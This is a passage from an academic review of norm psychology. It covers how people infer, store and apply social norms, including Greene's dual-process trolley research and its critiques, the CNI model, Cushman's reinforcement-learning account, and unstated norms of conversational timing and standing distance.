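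Ribbons were equally common in both groups, so participants could not have reached their answers just by assuming that whatever was common was right. They paid attention to who had broken the rule. But the researchers had told them that the island had rules and asked them to work one out. Adults can evidently infer a rule when they are looking for one. Learning how far to stand from a stranger is a different task, because people do that without looking for a rule.

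### Telling a norm from a preference

Outside the laboratory, nobody labels violations, so someone who sees a diner carry a tray across a foreign cafeteria has to decide whether the diner is following a norm or just likes things tidy. Tan and Ong, in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), proposed that people treat norms as causes of behaviour shared by everyone in a place, and desires as causes specific to one person. One diner's behaviour is therefore evidence about what the others are supposed to do, but not about what they want.

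The researchers tested this with 200 Americans and two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on the table while Casey looks on, and Casey can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy can object. Some participants supplied the models' inputs, such as how likely Bailey was to return the tray if the norm existed but Bailey did not want to. Others judged how likely the norm was to exist after seeing what the characters did, and the researchers compared these judgements with the models' output.

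Tan and Ong built three models. In the fullest, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly. The second leaves out the effect on desires, so people may do their duty while wanting something else. The third leaves out the direct effect, so a norm works only by making people want to comply.

Participants thought the norm more likely to exist after they saw someone comply with it, less likely after a violation, and more likely again if a bystander then objected. All three models followed these averages closely, and versions that left out either norms or desires did worse. Choosing among the three was harder. Participants said that a norm changes what people want, and that it also changes what they do when their desires stay the same. Only the fullest model allows both effects, and it fitted best in the littering story but worst in the tray story. Tan and Ong suspect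 that participants did not all have the same theory of how norms work.

Many participants were also sure that the norm existed before anyone in the story acted, which left little room for learning. They didn't have to infer the norm, because they read it in words: "People should return their trays after eating." The experiment is good evidence that people use norms to explain what others do, but it doesn't show in what form they hold the norms they follow themselves.

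### Accounts without stored rules

Heyes accepts that adults reason with rules, chiefly when they deliberate or talk about what people ought to do, but she thinks young children manage without them. A child learns to hand over a toy because giving has brought her hugs and smiles, just as she learns to reach because reaching has brought her toys. Enforcement may begin even more simply, because people and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises. A child will therefore be friendlier to somebody who behaves as usual. Her friendliness rewards that behaviour, although she neither knows that it is normative nor intends to reward it.

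By the age of three, some children who watch an adult handle an object protest when a puppet handles it differently. Many researchers conclude that these children have inferred a norm, but Heyes points out that they saw the action only once, performed by one person. They may protest because the change surprises them or because they expect to miss out on approval. She proposes testing this by rewarding some children beforehand for doing the opposite of what adults do. If protest depends on reward, those children should object when the puppet copies the adult. If it depends on an inferred norm, the rewards should make little difference.

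Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) agree with many of Heyes's criticisms of innate norm mechanisms but find her alternative too lean. In her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes (2022) grants that many of the studies controlled for how familiar and regular the actions were, but objects that they rarely compared two theories that make opposite predictions. This objection is fair, but it also applies to her own account until somebody runs the experiment with the rewards.

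Her evidence from adults is stronger. In one study she cites, people learned about an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar" and saw the length of each example and how good that length was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar blended the average length with the ideal one. If the mind kept norms in a separate database, information about what is merely common should not influence them so easily. The result is evidence against a database closed to such information, though a stored rule could still have distorted content.

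According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matteo Colombo proposes that the brain's reinforcement learning systems hold norms implicitly, in stored maps of the rewards that different environments offer. On such a map, loud talk would have a low value in a library and a higher one on a jogging path. The person does whatever has the highest value where they are, without a separate memory of the rule "be quiet". This learning can be model-free or model-based, and the two differ in how quickly behaviour changes when the rewards do.

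Brain imaging offers some support for this. Heyes describes experiments in which people rated faces or pieces of music and then learned whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. However, the experiments tested common opinions that nobody was required to hold. A map of past rewards also doesn't easily explain how people follow new instructions. Staff who read on Monday that they must book their desks by noon can comply the same day, before anyone has rewarded or scolded them for it.

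Jonathan Birch compares following norms with practising a craft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that people guide their behaviour with models of causes and effects that serve mainly to direct skilled action. A potter can feel the wall of a bowl getting too thin and correct it without consulting a rule about thickness. Similarly, someone in conversation might sense that a silence has gone on too long and say something. Birch thinks this ability evolved because people had to pass on difficult crafts such as toolmaking. Heyes finds the comparison compelling, but while Birch takes the skill to be implicit and genetically inherited, she thinks people learn it from their culture as part of explicit thought.

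The comparison suits norms of timing, distance and tone, which people adjust from moment to moment. It is less suited to a ban on cousin marriage, because most people comply by never marrying a cousin, and it is hard to see what skill that takes.

Westra and Andrews argue in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that no single mechanism explains all norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they think some norms may exist only as recurring patterns of interaction, and not in anybody's mind. Speaking distance could be an example. If everyone steps back when they feel crowded and leans in when they cannot hear, a usual distance will emerge that nobody has stored. But people who move abroad often keep standing at the distance that was normal at home, even though their new neighbours react differently, so they must have brought something with them, if only a threshold for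 feeling crowded.

### The objection to unconscious rules

The rival accounts would be unnecessary if it were clear what an unconscious rule is and that people have them. Heyes argues that it is not clear. Her argument has five steps:

1. The plain examples of rules are statements that somebody has written or spoken, such as "Drive on the right".
2. A rule in the mind must therefore be either a sentence in the head or something else.
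3. If it is a sentence in the head, then to define norms as mental rules is to assume the answer to the very question that norm psychology is supposed to investigate.
4. If it is something else, nobody has explained what makes it a rule and not some other mental representation.
5. It is not enough that behaviour fits a rule, because a rule can describe any regularity in nature.

This is why she prefers to define norm psychology by compliance, enforcement and commentary.

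The argument is about definitions, so it does not show that people lack stored rules, and Heyes leaves room for evidence that they have them. Step 4 is the easiest to dispute, because a theorist can say in advance what would count as storing a rule. A mind that represents a norm as a rule should be able to apply it to anything that meets its conditions, combine it with other rules, and revise it without disturbing the rest of what it knows. Experiments can test each of these abilities, and the representation need not be an English sentence.

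Westra and Andrews share Heyes's doubts about mental rules but replied that her definition brings rules back in. Heyes quotes them as asking, "what is compliance, if not compliance with a rule?" They ask the same about enforcement and commentary. People comply and enforce in so many ways that only a relation to a rule seems to unite these behaviors.

She answers by defining compliance as behaviour that other group members sustain through their reactions, and enforcement as behaviour that keeps others compliant by rewarding or punishing them. Commentary often includes stated rules, but a person can state a rule without having acted on it.

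The two definitions refer to each other, which is harmless as long as an observer can identify both behaviours together, but they seem too broad. When a toddler screams in the supermarket until her parents buy sweets, her reactions sustain their behaviour. By these definitions the screaming looks like enforcement and the buying like compliance, although no community demands that parents give in. To exclude the toddler, Heyes would have to add that people hold each other to the behaviour more generally, and anyone who describes what they hold each other to will be stating a rule.

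So Westra and Andrews are right that compliance presupposes a rule in some sense. But the rule belongs to a description of the community, and neither they nor Heyes thinks it must also be in people's heads. Heyes warns against confusing the two. Rules in members' heads explain a group's rule against spitting no better than members' beliefs about the group's size explain its size. Explaining the group's rule also requires looking at its history, surroundings and institutions.

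### Telling a stored rule from behaviour that fits one

A stored rule, a set of exemplars and a map of rewards can all produce the same behaviour in familiar situations, but they lead to different behaviour in new ones. Suppose someone has learned to keep her voice down in three libraries and then enters a garden where a few people sit reading. If she has stored the rule "be quiet where people are reading", she will lower her voice because people are reading. If she has stored exemplars, she should lower it only slightly, because the garden is not much like the libraries. If she has stored rewards for particular places, she will have to learn how to behave in the garden from how people there react to her.

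In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), Nichols and Gerald Gaus ran a test in which rules and resemblance predict opposite answers. Some participants learned that mice may enter the red barn and that mice may enter the yellow barn. A green barn resembles both, so judging by resemblance would suggest that mice may enter it too, but participants inferred that mice may not. Those who learned two prohibitions inferred that whatever the rules did not forbid was allowed, though less readily if the action might do harm. Participants seem to have considered why a teacher would mention only those two barns.

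This is good evidence that people can reason from rules, but they received the rules as sentences. Heyes could accept the result without changing her account, since she already holds that people use rules in deliberate thought and in talk. The same pattern would count against her account if it appeared in norms that people had picked up by observation and could not state.

Another test is whether a norm carries over from a person's own behaviour to their treatment of others. Heyes cites research in which people who had been under institutions that effectively punish stinginess gave more in later games, but did not punish stingy players more. She argues that a belief that giving is right should have affected both, so the institutions probably trained only a habit of giving. But people who are used to an institution that punishes may instead leave the punishing to it. The test would be more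 convincing if participants only had to say whether a stingy player had done wrong, which costs them nothing.

Even perfect generalisation would not prove that somebody has stored a rule, because a network trained on enough cases may treat new ones just as a rule would without containing anything that corresponds to the rule. Mistakes and hesitations would be more informative. If people rely on remembered cases, they should be slower and less consistent with unusual ones, and reminding them of a particular case should change their verdict on a similar one. People who apply a stored rule should reach the same verdict with or without the reminder, as long as they agree that the rule's conditions apply.

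An experiment on an implicit norm could combine these tests. Newcomers to a simulated community might learn, only from other people's reactions, to stand further from people who outrank them. The experimenters would then introduce new ranks and settings, and afterwards ask the newcomers to state the norm. If those who could not state it still kept the right distance in every new case, however unlike the old ones, they would probably have something that works like a rule. If their accuracy fell as the cases became less familiar, exemplars or learned values would explain their behaviour better.

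## Fast and slow processes in moral judgement

A mind may apply its norms quickly or slowly, however it stores them. The best-known account of this difference in moral psychology is Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. Greene proposes that people reach moral judgements in two ways. An automatic process produces a quick emotional reaction against certain acts, and a deliberate process works out which option would have the best consequences.

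Greene tested the theory with dilemmas in which the fast and slow processes should disagree. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say diverting it is acceptable. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people say this is wrong. Both acts kill one person and save five, but on Greene's account, the thought of pushing someone to their death sets off a strong automatic reaction and the thought of hitting a switch does not.

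Psychologists call an answer that accepts the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. They call a refusal "deontological", after theories in which some acts are wrong no matter how much good they would do. These labels classify only the answers, so someone who gives a utilitarian answer need not have reasoned as a utilitarian would.

### The 2001 brain-imaging study

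For *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and four colleagues ran two experiments with nine people each. Every participant judged 60 dilemmas in a scanner that tracked brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. Two coders classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the proposed act was likely to do serious bodily harm to particular people, and if the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. The personal dilemmas included Footbridge and stealing one person's organs to save five others, while the impersonal ones included Switch and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

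In both experiments, three brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active during personal dilemmas than during the other two kinds, while parietal areas associated with working memory were less active. In the second experiment, the team also timed the answers and found that participants took longer to call a personal violation "appropriate" than to call it "inappropriate". For the other dilemmas, response times did not differ significantly between the two answers. Greene's team compared the delay to the one in the Stroop task, in which people are slow to say "green" when they see the word "red" in green ink. Similarly, people who approve of pushing the stranger have to answer against their first reaction.

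The scans are weaker evidence than they may seem, and not only because the samples were small. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the 2001 study compared kinds of dilemma, rather than comparing people who approved of an act with people who refused. The areas it linked to emotion also have other functions. Neuroscientists now describe them as part of the default mode network, which is active when people's minds wander and perhaps also when they hold details in memory.

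In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) later compared people's brain activity when they approved of a personal violation for the greater good with their activity when they refused. Approval came with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which the researchers associated with abstract reasoning and control, but also in an area they associated with emotion. They accepted that this was a problem for any simple pairing of utilitarian judgement with "cognition" and of refusal with "emotion".

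The timing result did not hold up when McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed the same data dilemma by dilemma in 2009. In a few of the personal dilemmas, fewer than 5% of people had approved of the proposed act. Once these dilemmas were removed, approval of personal violations was no longer especially slow. People presumably reject an act quickly when there is little to say for it, and these quick rejections had lowered the average time for "inappropriate". People still took longer over personal dilemmas in general.

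Greene (2009) conceded in his reply, *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, that his critics had "convincingly overturned" his group's interpretation. But he argued that they had conflated the dual-process theory with the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas, and that newer evidence supported the theory without relying on that distinction.

### Judging under load

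Some of that newer evidence came from interfering with deliberation. In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) used only dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In one, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group in hiding unless a parent smothers a crying baby. The text of each dilemma appeared on a screen letter by letter. In the load condition, participants also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared in a stream of digits.

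If utilitarian answers depend on deliberation, the extra task should make them slower or less common and hardly affect deontological answers. The task slowed utilitarian answers without changing the speed of deontological ones, but it did not make utilitarian answers less common. Participants may have compensated for the distraction by taking more time. The result suggests that approving of such a sacrifice takes some controlled thought, but it doesn't show that distraction makes people more likely to refuse.

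Later experiments on that second effect had conflicting results. Trémolière and Bonnefon had people remember a pattern of dots while they judged whether to kill one person to save either five or 500. A harder pattern reduced the number of utilitarian answers when five lives were at stake but made no difference when 500 were. This fits the theory if people don't need to deliberate when the number is as large as 500. But critics noticed that the larger number raised approval only when the pattern was hard, which is odd if memory load weakens the process that weighs the number of lives.

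*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) reports a much larger test, in which 543 people answered under time pressure and 559 had to wait before answering. The first group gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas and the second to 45.3%. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. A separate experiment on cognitive load also found no significant effect. Quinlan and Cohen argue that with more than 1,400 participants, low statistical power cannot explain these results. That is convincing for time pressure, but the load experiment had only 311 participants and could have missed a small effect.

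*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes the effect of cognitive load as a subject of ongoing debate and cites several experiments in which memorising dots or digits did reduce utilitarian choices. Load may well matter for some dilemmas and some tasks, but such an inconsistent effect is weak evidence for a general division between fast refusal and slow calculation.

### Utilitarian first answers

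Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the order of the two processes more directly in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019). They asked people for the first answer that came to mind, then let them think and answer again. If people reach utilitarian judgements by correcting an initial refusal, most of those who end with a utilitarian answer should start with a deontological one.

Quinlan and Cohen report that only about 11% of the pairs of answers went from deontological to utilitarian. About 74% were utilitarian both times and 10% were deontological both times. So about 87% of the pairs that ended with a utilitarian answer also began with one.

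One objection is that people begin to deliberate while still reading the dilemma, so a first answer is never purely intuitive. The choice of dilemmas may also matter. About 85% of final answers accepted the sacrifice, whereas most people refuse to push the stranger off the footbridge, so these dilemmas probably provoked a milder reaction on average.

A different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion. In three studies reported in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Michał Białek and De Neys gave people a demanding memory task along with two sorts of dilemma. In one sort, the best consequences required a forbidden act, and in the other they did not. Participants found the first sort harder and were less confident in their answers, and the memory task did not reduce this sensitivity. The pattern held even for people who gave deontological answers. They seem to have noticed, without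 deliberating, that they were declining to save lives. The researchers conclude that intuition may supply both the deontological answer and the one that favors the best consequences.

In a 2023 commentary, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene accepted De Neys's argument that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. But he maintained that two distinct processes still produce the competing responses, and he considered brain injuries the best evidence for this. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to bring emotion into decisions, are more likely than other people to approve of sacrifices such as pushing the stranger. If a single process weighed everything together, it would be harder to explain why an injury would remove one side of the conflict and leave the other.

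Quinlan and Cohen are not persuaded. In one study of six such patients, the damage included a region that Greene's group had earlier credited with utilitarian reasoning, so the patients should have given fewer utilitarian answers. Greene's group replied that the injury had removed the emotional reaction that this region would otherwise have had to overcome, and that a neighbouring region did the reasoning. This may be true, but the theory is hard to refute with evidence from patients if its proponents can reassign functions from one region to another.

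### What a refusal measures

All these studies take a refusal as a sign of one process and an approval as a sign of the other. Quinlan and Cohen object that this assumes people have no third way of deciding, that a given process always leads to the same choice, and that neither process makes mistakes. Five professional philosophers examined a set of dilemmas based on Greene's and found that only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

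A refusal is ambiguous even in a well-made dilemma. Someone who declines to push the stranger may care about the norm against killing, may care little about the five lives, or may dislike taking action of any kind. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues designed the CNI model (2017) to separate these possibilities by estimating sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

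The model needs four versions of each dilemma. A norm either prohibits or prescribes the act, and the benefits of acting are either greater or smaller than the costs. In the footbridge dilemma, a norm prohibits an act whose benefits are greater than its costs. When a lifeguard sees a swimmer in trouble, a norm prescribes helping, but the costs may be greater than the benefits if leaving the post would put several other swimmers in danger.

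The model treats each answer as the end of a path through a tree with three forks:

1. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better consequences, and the path ends there.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, the person does what the norm requires.
3. If neither consequences nor the norm has settled the matter, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

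The third column below gives the formulas, which come from multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding up the branches that end in action. The last two columns apply them to two imaginary people. Ana has C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6. Ben has C = 0.2, N = 0 and I = 0.7. His N of 0 means he is completely indifferent to norms.

| Norm | Benefits of acting | Probability of acting | Ana | Ben |
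|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibits the act | Greater than costs | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 44% | 44% |
| Prohibits the act | Smaller than costs | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 14% | 24% |
| Prescribes the act | Greater than costs | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 79% | 44% |
| Prescribes the act | Smaller than costs | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 49% | 24% |

A researcher who used only dilemmas like footbridge would see only the first row and conclude that Ana and Ben judge alike. The other rows show that Ana often follows norms and Ben never does. This affects how we should interpret the experiments on load. Gawronski and colleagues found that load increased the general preference for inaction and did not reduce sensitivity to consequences. In a footbridge dilemma, a tired or distracted person who just prefers to do nothing would look like a deontologist.

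The tree also assumes that consequences come before norms, so N measures only how often a norm decides a case that consequences have left open. The model does not allow for people who weigh the two against each other. Quinlan and Cohen add that it does not account for error. A person who tries to bring about the best result but miscalculates will appear to care less about consequences than they do. The model still improves on a single yes-or-no answer, and it measures sensitivity to norms without assuming that people apply them quickly.

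### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, argues that the contrast between emotion and reason was never an adequate way to separate the two processes. The process that leads people to favour saving five lives must make them care about that outcome, so it needs some feeling as well as arithmetic. The process that leads them to object to pushing someone must analyse the act to distinguish it from flipping a switch. Cushman proposes instead that one process assigns value to acts and the other to outcomes, and he links these processes to two families of reinforcement learning algorithms.

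A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every experience. In the standard form of the equation,

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the reward or penalty that follows, and s′ is the next situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the stored value, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The expression in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. In Cushman's example, a learner that expects 1.3 and receives 2.0 might raise its estimate to 1.5.

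The value of the next action counts towards the value of this one, so value spreads backwards. If pressing a lever brings food, pressing becomes valuable, and then so does walking up to the lever. The learner comes to find each action in the chain attractive but keeps no record of why.

A *model-based* learner stores a picture of how the world works and calculates values from it when they are needed:

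Q(s, a) = sum over every possible s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and R is the reward for reaching s′. A learner that uses P and R can change its choices as soon as it learns a new fact, but it may have to search through a great many possible futures.

Rats seem to have both abilities. Experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, fed them until they lost interest in eating, and put them back in the apparatus. The rats kept pressing under some conditions, as a model-free learner would, but stopped under others, as they would if they expected the lever to produce food they didn't want.

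An aversion can outlast its purpose in the same way. Suppose a father learns not to let the front door slam because the noise wakes his baby. A slam that wakes the baby is worth −10 to him. A harmless slam is worth +1, since it saves him from putting down the shopping, and closing the door gently is worth 0. His stored value for slamming the door starts at 0 and his learning rate is 0.5. Nothing after the slam affects the reward, so the γ term drops out. After three slams, the family moves the cot out of earshot.

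| Event | Stored (model-free) value of slamming | Calculated (model-based) value |
|---|---|---|
| First slam, baby wakes | −5 | −10 |
| Second slam, baby wakes | −7.5 | −10 |
| Third slam, baby wakes | −8.75 | −10 |
| Cot moves out of earshot | −8.75 | +1 |
| Fourth slam, nobody wakes | −3.88 | +1 |
| Fifth slam, nobody wakes | −1.44 | +1 |
| Sixth slam, nobody wakes | −0.22 | +1 |
| Seventh slam, nobody wakes | +0.39 | +1 |

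If the father goes by his stored values, he will never reach the fourth slam, because closing the door gently still looks better to him than slamming it. He therefore never has the experience that would correct those values. He may know that the baby can't hear the door and still wince at the thought of letting it slam.

Cushman explains the trolley cases similarly. Pushing people has usually ended badly, on the playground and in films, so it has a negative stored value, while flipping switches has no such history. This also explains why people judge harm more harshly when it is a means than when it is a side effect, which personal contact does not explain. People can store values for mental steps as well as for movements, and adopting the subgoal "harm this person" has usually led to trouble, unlike adopting "divert this train".

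It may also explain why people condemn killing more than letting die. The brain circuits that learn from punishment mostly attach negative value to actions, and hardly any value to the ever-present option of doing nothing. In one imaging study, people who condemned harmful omissions more showed more activity in brain areas for cognitive control, but the study found no such relationship for harmful acts.

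### Aversion without harm

The most direct evidence for values attached to acts comes from *Simulating Murder*, a 2012 study by Cushman, Gray, Gaffey and Mendes. They had people perform harmless imitations of violent acts, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter, hitting a plastic doll against a table, or hitting a pipe under a trouser leg with a hammer. The participants knew nobody would get hurt. Yet their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements with no violent meaning.

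Watching had no more effect than the harmless movements. Cushman argues that if participants had merely been imagining the injury, watching should have disturbed them as much as acting. This is good evidence that the action itself disturbed them, although swinging the hammer oneself may also make the imagined injury more vivid. In related research, people who said they would be most upset by performing a harmless act that looks violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, gave more deontological answers to dilemmas, even when the two tasks were two years apart. How much they said seeing injuries would upset them predicted these answers weakly or not at all.

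Few of the participants can have learned the consequences of shooting somebody in the face from their own experience. Cushman replies that people also acquire stored values by watching and listening to others. This weakens an objection to Colombo's proposal that the brain holds norms as maps of past rewards, because a new instruction could change a stored value before anyone has rewarded or punished the person for following it.

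People may rely particularly on stored values when they learn from other people's pain. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) had people learn which choices would avoid painful electric shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. Participants relied more on model-free learning when the stranger would get the shock. The task did not involve any norm, but it shows how an aversion to harming others could build up without much reflection. James Blair explains psychopathy similarly. Most children come to dislike hitting and deceiving because these acts lead to signs of distress. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making* (Greene and Young, 2020) describes his view that psychopathy arises mainly from a fault in the amygdala, a brain structure crucial to this kind of learning.

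Cushman does not claim that all aversions to acts are learned in this way. The aversion to sibling incest seems to depend partly on an evolved mechanism that detects kin. In *Models of Morality* (2013), Molly Crockett proposed the same two systems and added a third that responds to rewards and threats by reflex.

### Where a norm could enter

The two equations have no term for a norm, so a norm must work by changing one of the quantities they contain. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, place the rival explanations of why people comply within reinforcement learning and ask which quantities a norm might alter. The four candidates imply different behaviour once nobody can enforce the norm. Suppose a reader who never takes calls in the library is alone there one evening when her phone rings.

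| What the norm changes | Why she ignores calls by day | What she should do when alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Breaking the norm feels bad in itself | Ignore the call |
| Predicted consequences | She expects the librarian to object | Answer it at once |
| Stored value | Talking in libraries has gone badly before | Ignore it at first, and relax after some harmless calls |
| Choice of options | Answering doesn't occur to her | Ignore it until something makes her think of answering |

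These can combine. Over the years, the expectation of a scolding may turn into a stored aversion, and an option with a very bad value may eventually stop coming to mind. Cushman describes a mechanism that would allow this, since the circuits that learn the value of actions also seem to control which thoughts enter working memory.

Researchers have tested whether norm compliance is automatic by hurrying people in economic games, where hurried players often cooperate more. Morris and Cushman point out that this may show only that time pressure makes people kinder. To show that pressure increases compliance, an experimenter would also have to vary whether the norm is present, and few have done so. Cone and Rand came close by framing a game as either competitive or cooperative. Players cooperated more under time pressure in the competitive version too, but the competitive frame had lowered contributions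 by only about one cent out of forty, so it had hardly created a norm of competition.

### Stated rules on both sides

Greene proposes that the most rule-like norms work largely through the fast process. Anyone can state the norm "Do not kill an innocent person", and Kant defended such prohibitions by reasoning, but Greene attributes the refusal to push the man off the footbridge to an automatic reaction. He attributes the comparison of outcomes to the deliberate process, and that comparison may not involve a stored norm at all. If he is right, the distinction between explicit and implicit norms does not match the distinction between slow and fast processes.

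These judgements also draw finer distinctions than the norm people would quote, so the automatic reaction is not simply a quick application of that norm. Bartels (2008) observes that a person who strictly followed a rule against intentional killing might condemn both switch and footbridge, while a person who only counted lives would accept both. Most people do neither. Greene's 2001 paper describes a variant in which the side track loops back, so that the trolley will still kill the five unless it hits the one man's body. Diverting the trolley uses him as a means, just as pushing the stranger does, but most people accept diverting it. Many people cannot justify their verdict when asked.

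People also apply explicit norms deliberately. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes deliberation that draws on people's awareness of their moral commitments. Cushman admits that this does not fit neatly into his scheme. Like a stored aversion, a ban on eating pork concerns an act, but people pass it on in words and often have to think about whether it covers the food in front of them.

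He suggests two ways to reconcile the ban with his theory. One is that a stated rule gains its force by becoming fast and automatic, as when somebody who has resolved never to answer e-mail at dinner no longer feels the urge. The other is that an automatic process determines when a rule comes to mind, and the person then applies it through slow, deliberate reasoning. A poker player, for example, has learned to call up the rule "hide your emotions" at the card table and to drop it afterwards, when friends are telling jokes.

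Ordinary norms fill all four combinations of statability and application:

| | Applied automatically | Applied deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit norm** | A customer joins the end of a queue | A host reads a label to check for pork before a Muslim guest arrives |
| **Implicit norm** | A man softens his voice when a friend begins to cry | A speaker considers whether a joke would be out of place at a funeral |

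The speaker at the funeral may think for an hour, imagine how each relative would react, and reach a firm decision without finding a rule that settles it. Other researchers propose a further deliberate process, in which people ask what everyone concerned could agree to. This process need not start from a stated rule either.

Designers of fast-and-slow AI systems could therefore go wrong by citing Greene as a reason to put written rules in a slow module and learned know-how in a fast one. A robot that looks after a patient at home may need to stop at once when a child reaches for the medicine, even though that rule is easy to write down. It may need much longer to judge whether to mention the patient's illness in front of a visitor, a decision for which its designers will have no precise rule.

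## Norms people follow but cannot state

In conversation, people usually begin answering a yes-or-no question about a fifth of a second after it ends, but hardly anyone could state this timing. Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, measured it in video recordings of everyday talk in ten languages, including major world languages and languages of small indigenous communities. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, and averages for individual languages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. In all ten languages, people avoided both talking over each other and leaving silences.

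### Timing, distance and politeness at home

Analysts can state rules for this behaviour. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson published a set in 1974, which Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, summarise. The rules apply at each point where a speaker could be finished:

1. If the speaker has picked somebody to go next, for example by name or with a look, that person should start and the speaker should stop.
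2. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on.

Most people could state "don't interrupt" and perhaps "answer when you're asked", but few could list all the rules of conversational turn-taking. The rules don't specify the typical 200-millisecond gap between turns, and speakers need not have stored that figure anywhere. Preparing even one word takes at least 600 milliseconds, so a listener has to predict when the other person's turn will end and prepare an answer in advance. If listeners then speak as soon as the turn seems to be over, the gaps will be short without anyone aiming for a particular length.

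Critics doubt that people aim for one speaker at a time. In the recordings that Mattias Heldner and Jens Edlund studied, about 40% of speaker changes involved some overlap, and fewer than 1% had no gap or overlap at all. Levinson and Torreira reply that listeners do not notice gaps or overlaps shorter than about 120 milliseconds, and that overlaps take up less than 5% of the time people spend talking. The regularity also has limits. Speakers of Garrwa, an Australian language, took 0.75 seconds on average to answer questions in the conversations that *Expanded transition spaces* describes, though that figure comes from only 62 questions and a different method.

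A regularity becomes a norm only if people demand it of one another. People do demand that others not interrupt, and they scold children who do. They react differently to a late reply, by drawing conclusions from the delay. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to precede unwelcome answers. In one recorded phone call, a man asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers "Probably not" himself. He takes the silence as a no but doesn't blame anybody for it. So there is better evidence for a norm against starting too early than for one against starting too late.

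The same question arises about how far apart people stand. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, asked 8,943 people in 42 countries to mark, on a scale between two drawn figures, how close another person could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. On average they chose 135 centimetres for a stranger, 92 for an acquaintance and 32 for someone close to them. For each extra degree in a place's average temperature, people wanted strangers 0.8 centimetres nearer and intimates 1.3 centimetres further away, a pattern nobody has in mind when saying "don't stand too close".

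As the researchers stress, these are preferences marked on paper, and people may stand at different distances in practice. The study also didn't ask participants how close others *ought* to stand. But the method is useful because people could mark the distance they preferred without being able to describe it or knowing what 135 centimetres looks like.

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel looked for unstated norms by having his students break them. *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) describes students who asked friends to explain ordinary remarks. When one friend mentioned having had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant, and the friend was stunned and then cross. In another exercise, students behaved at home like polite strangers. They used formal address, avoided anything personal and spoke only when spoken to. According to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*,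 nine of the 49 students could not go through with it. Some of the other families reacted with bewilderment, embarrassment or anger, and asked whether the student was ill. Most were not amused when the students explained the exercise, and one student's sister coldly objected that the family were not rats.

No family has a rule against being too polite, and nobody would have listed one if Garfinkel had asked. But his exercises are anecdotes, with no comparison group and with students as the only observers. They also fail to separate surprise from anger. A mother who asks "Are you sick?" is surprised and worried, but people are also surprised by things that break no norm, such as a brother who suddenly eats breakfast with his left hand. Anger is better evidence that the family felt entitled to different behaviour. A better version of the exercise would include some harmless oddities and compare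 how often each kind of behaviour brought blame as well as surprise.

### Three principles of harm

Breaching shows that people hold an expectation but not exactly what it is. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used a more precise method. They first established which distinctions people's judgements followed, and then asked the same people to explain the difference. They tested three principles:

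- *Action*: harm that someone causes by acting is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act.
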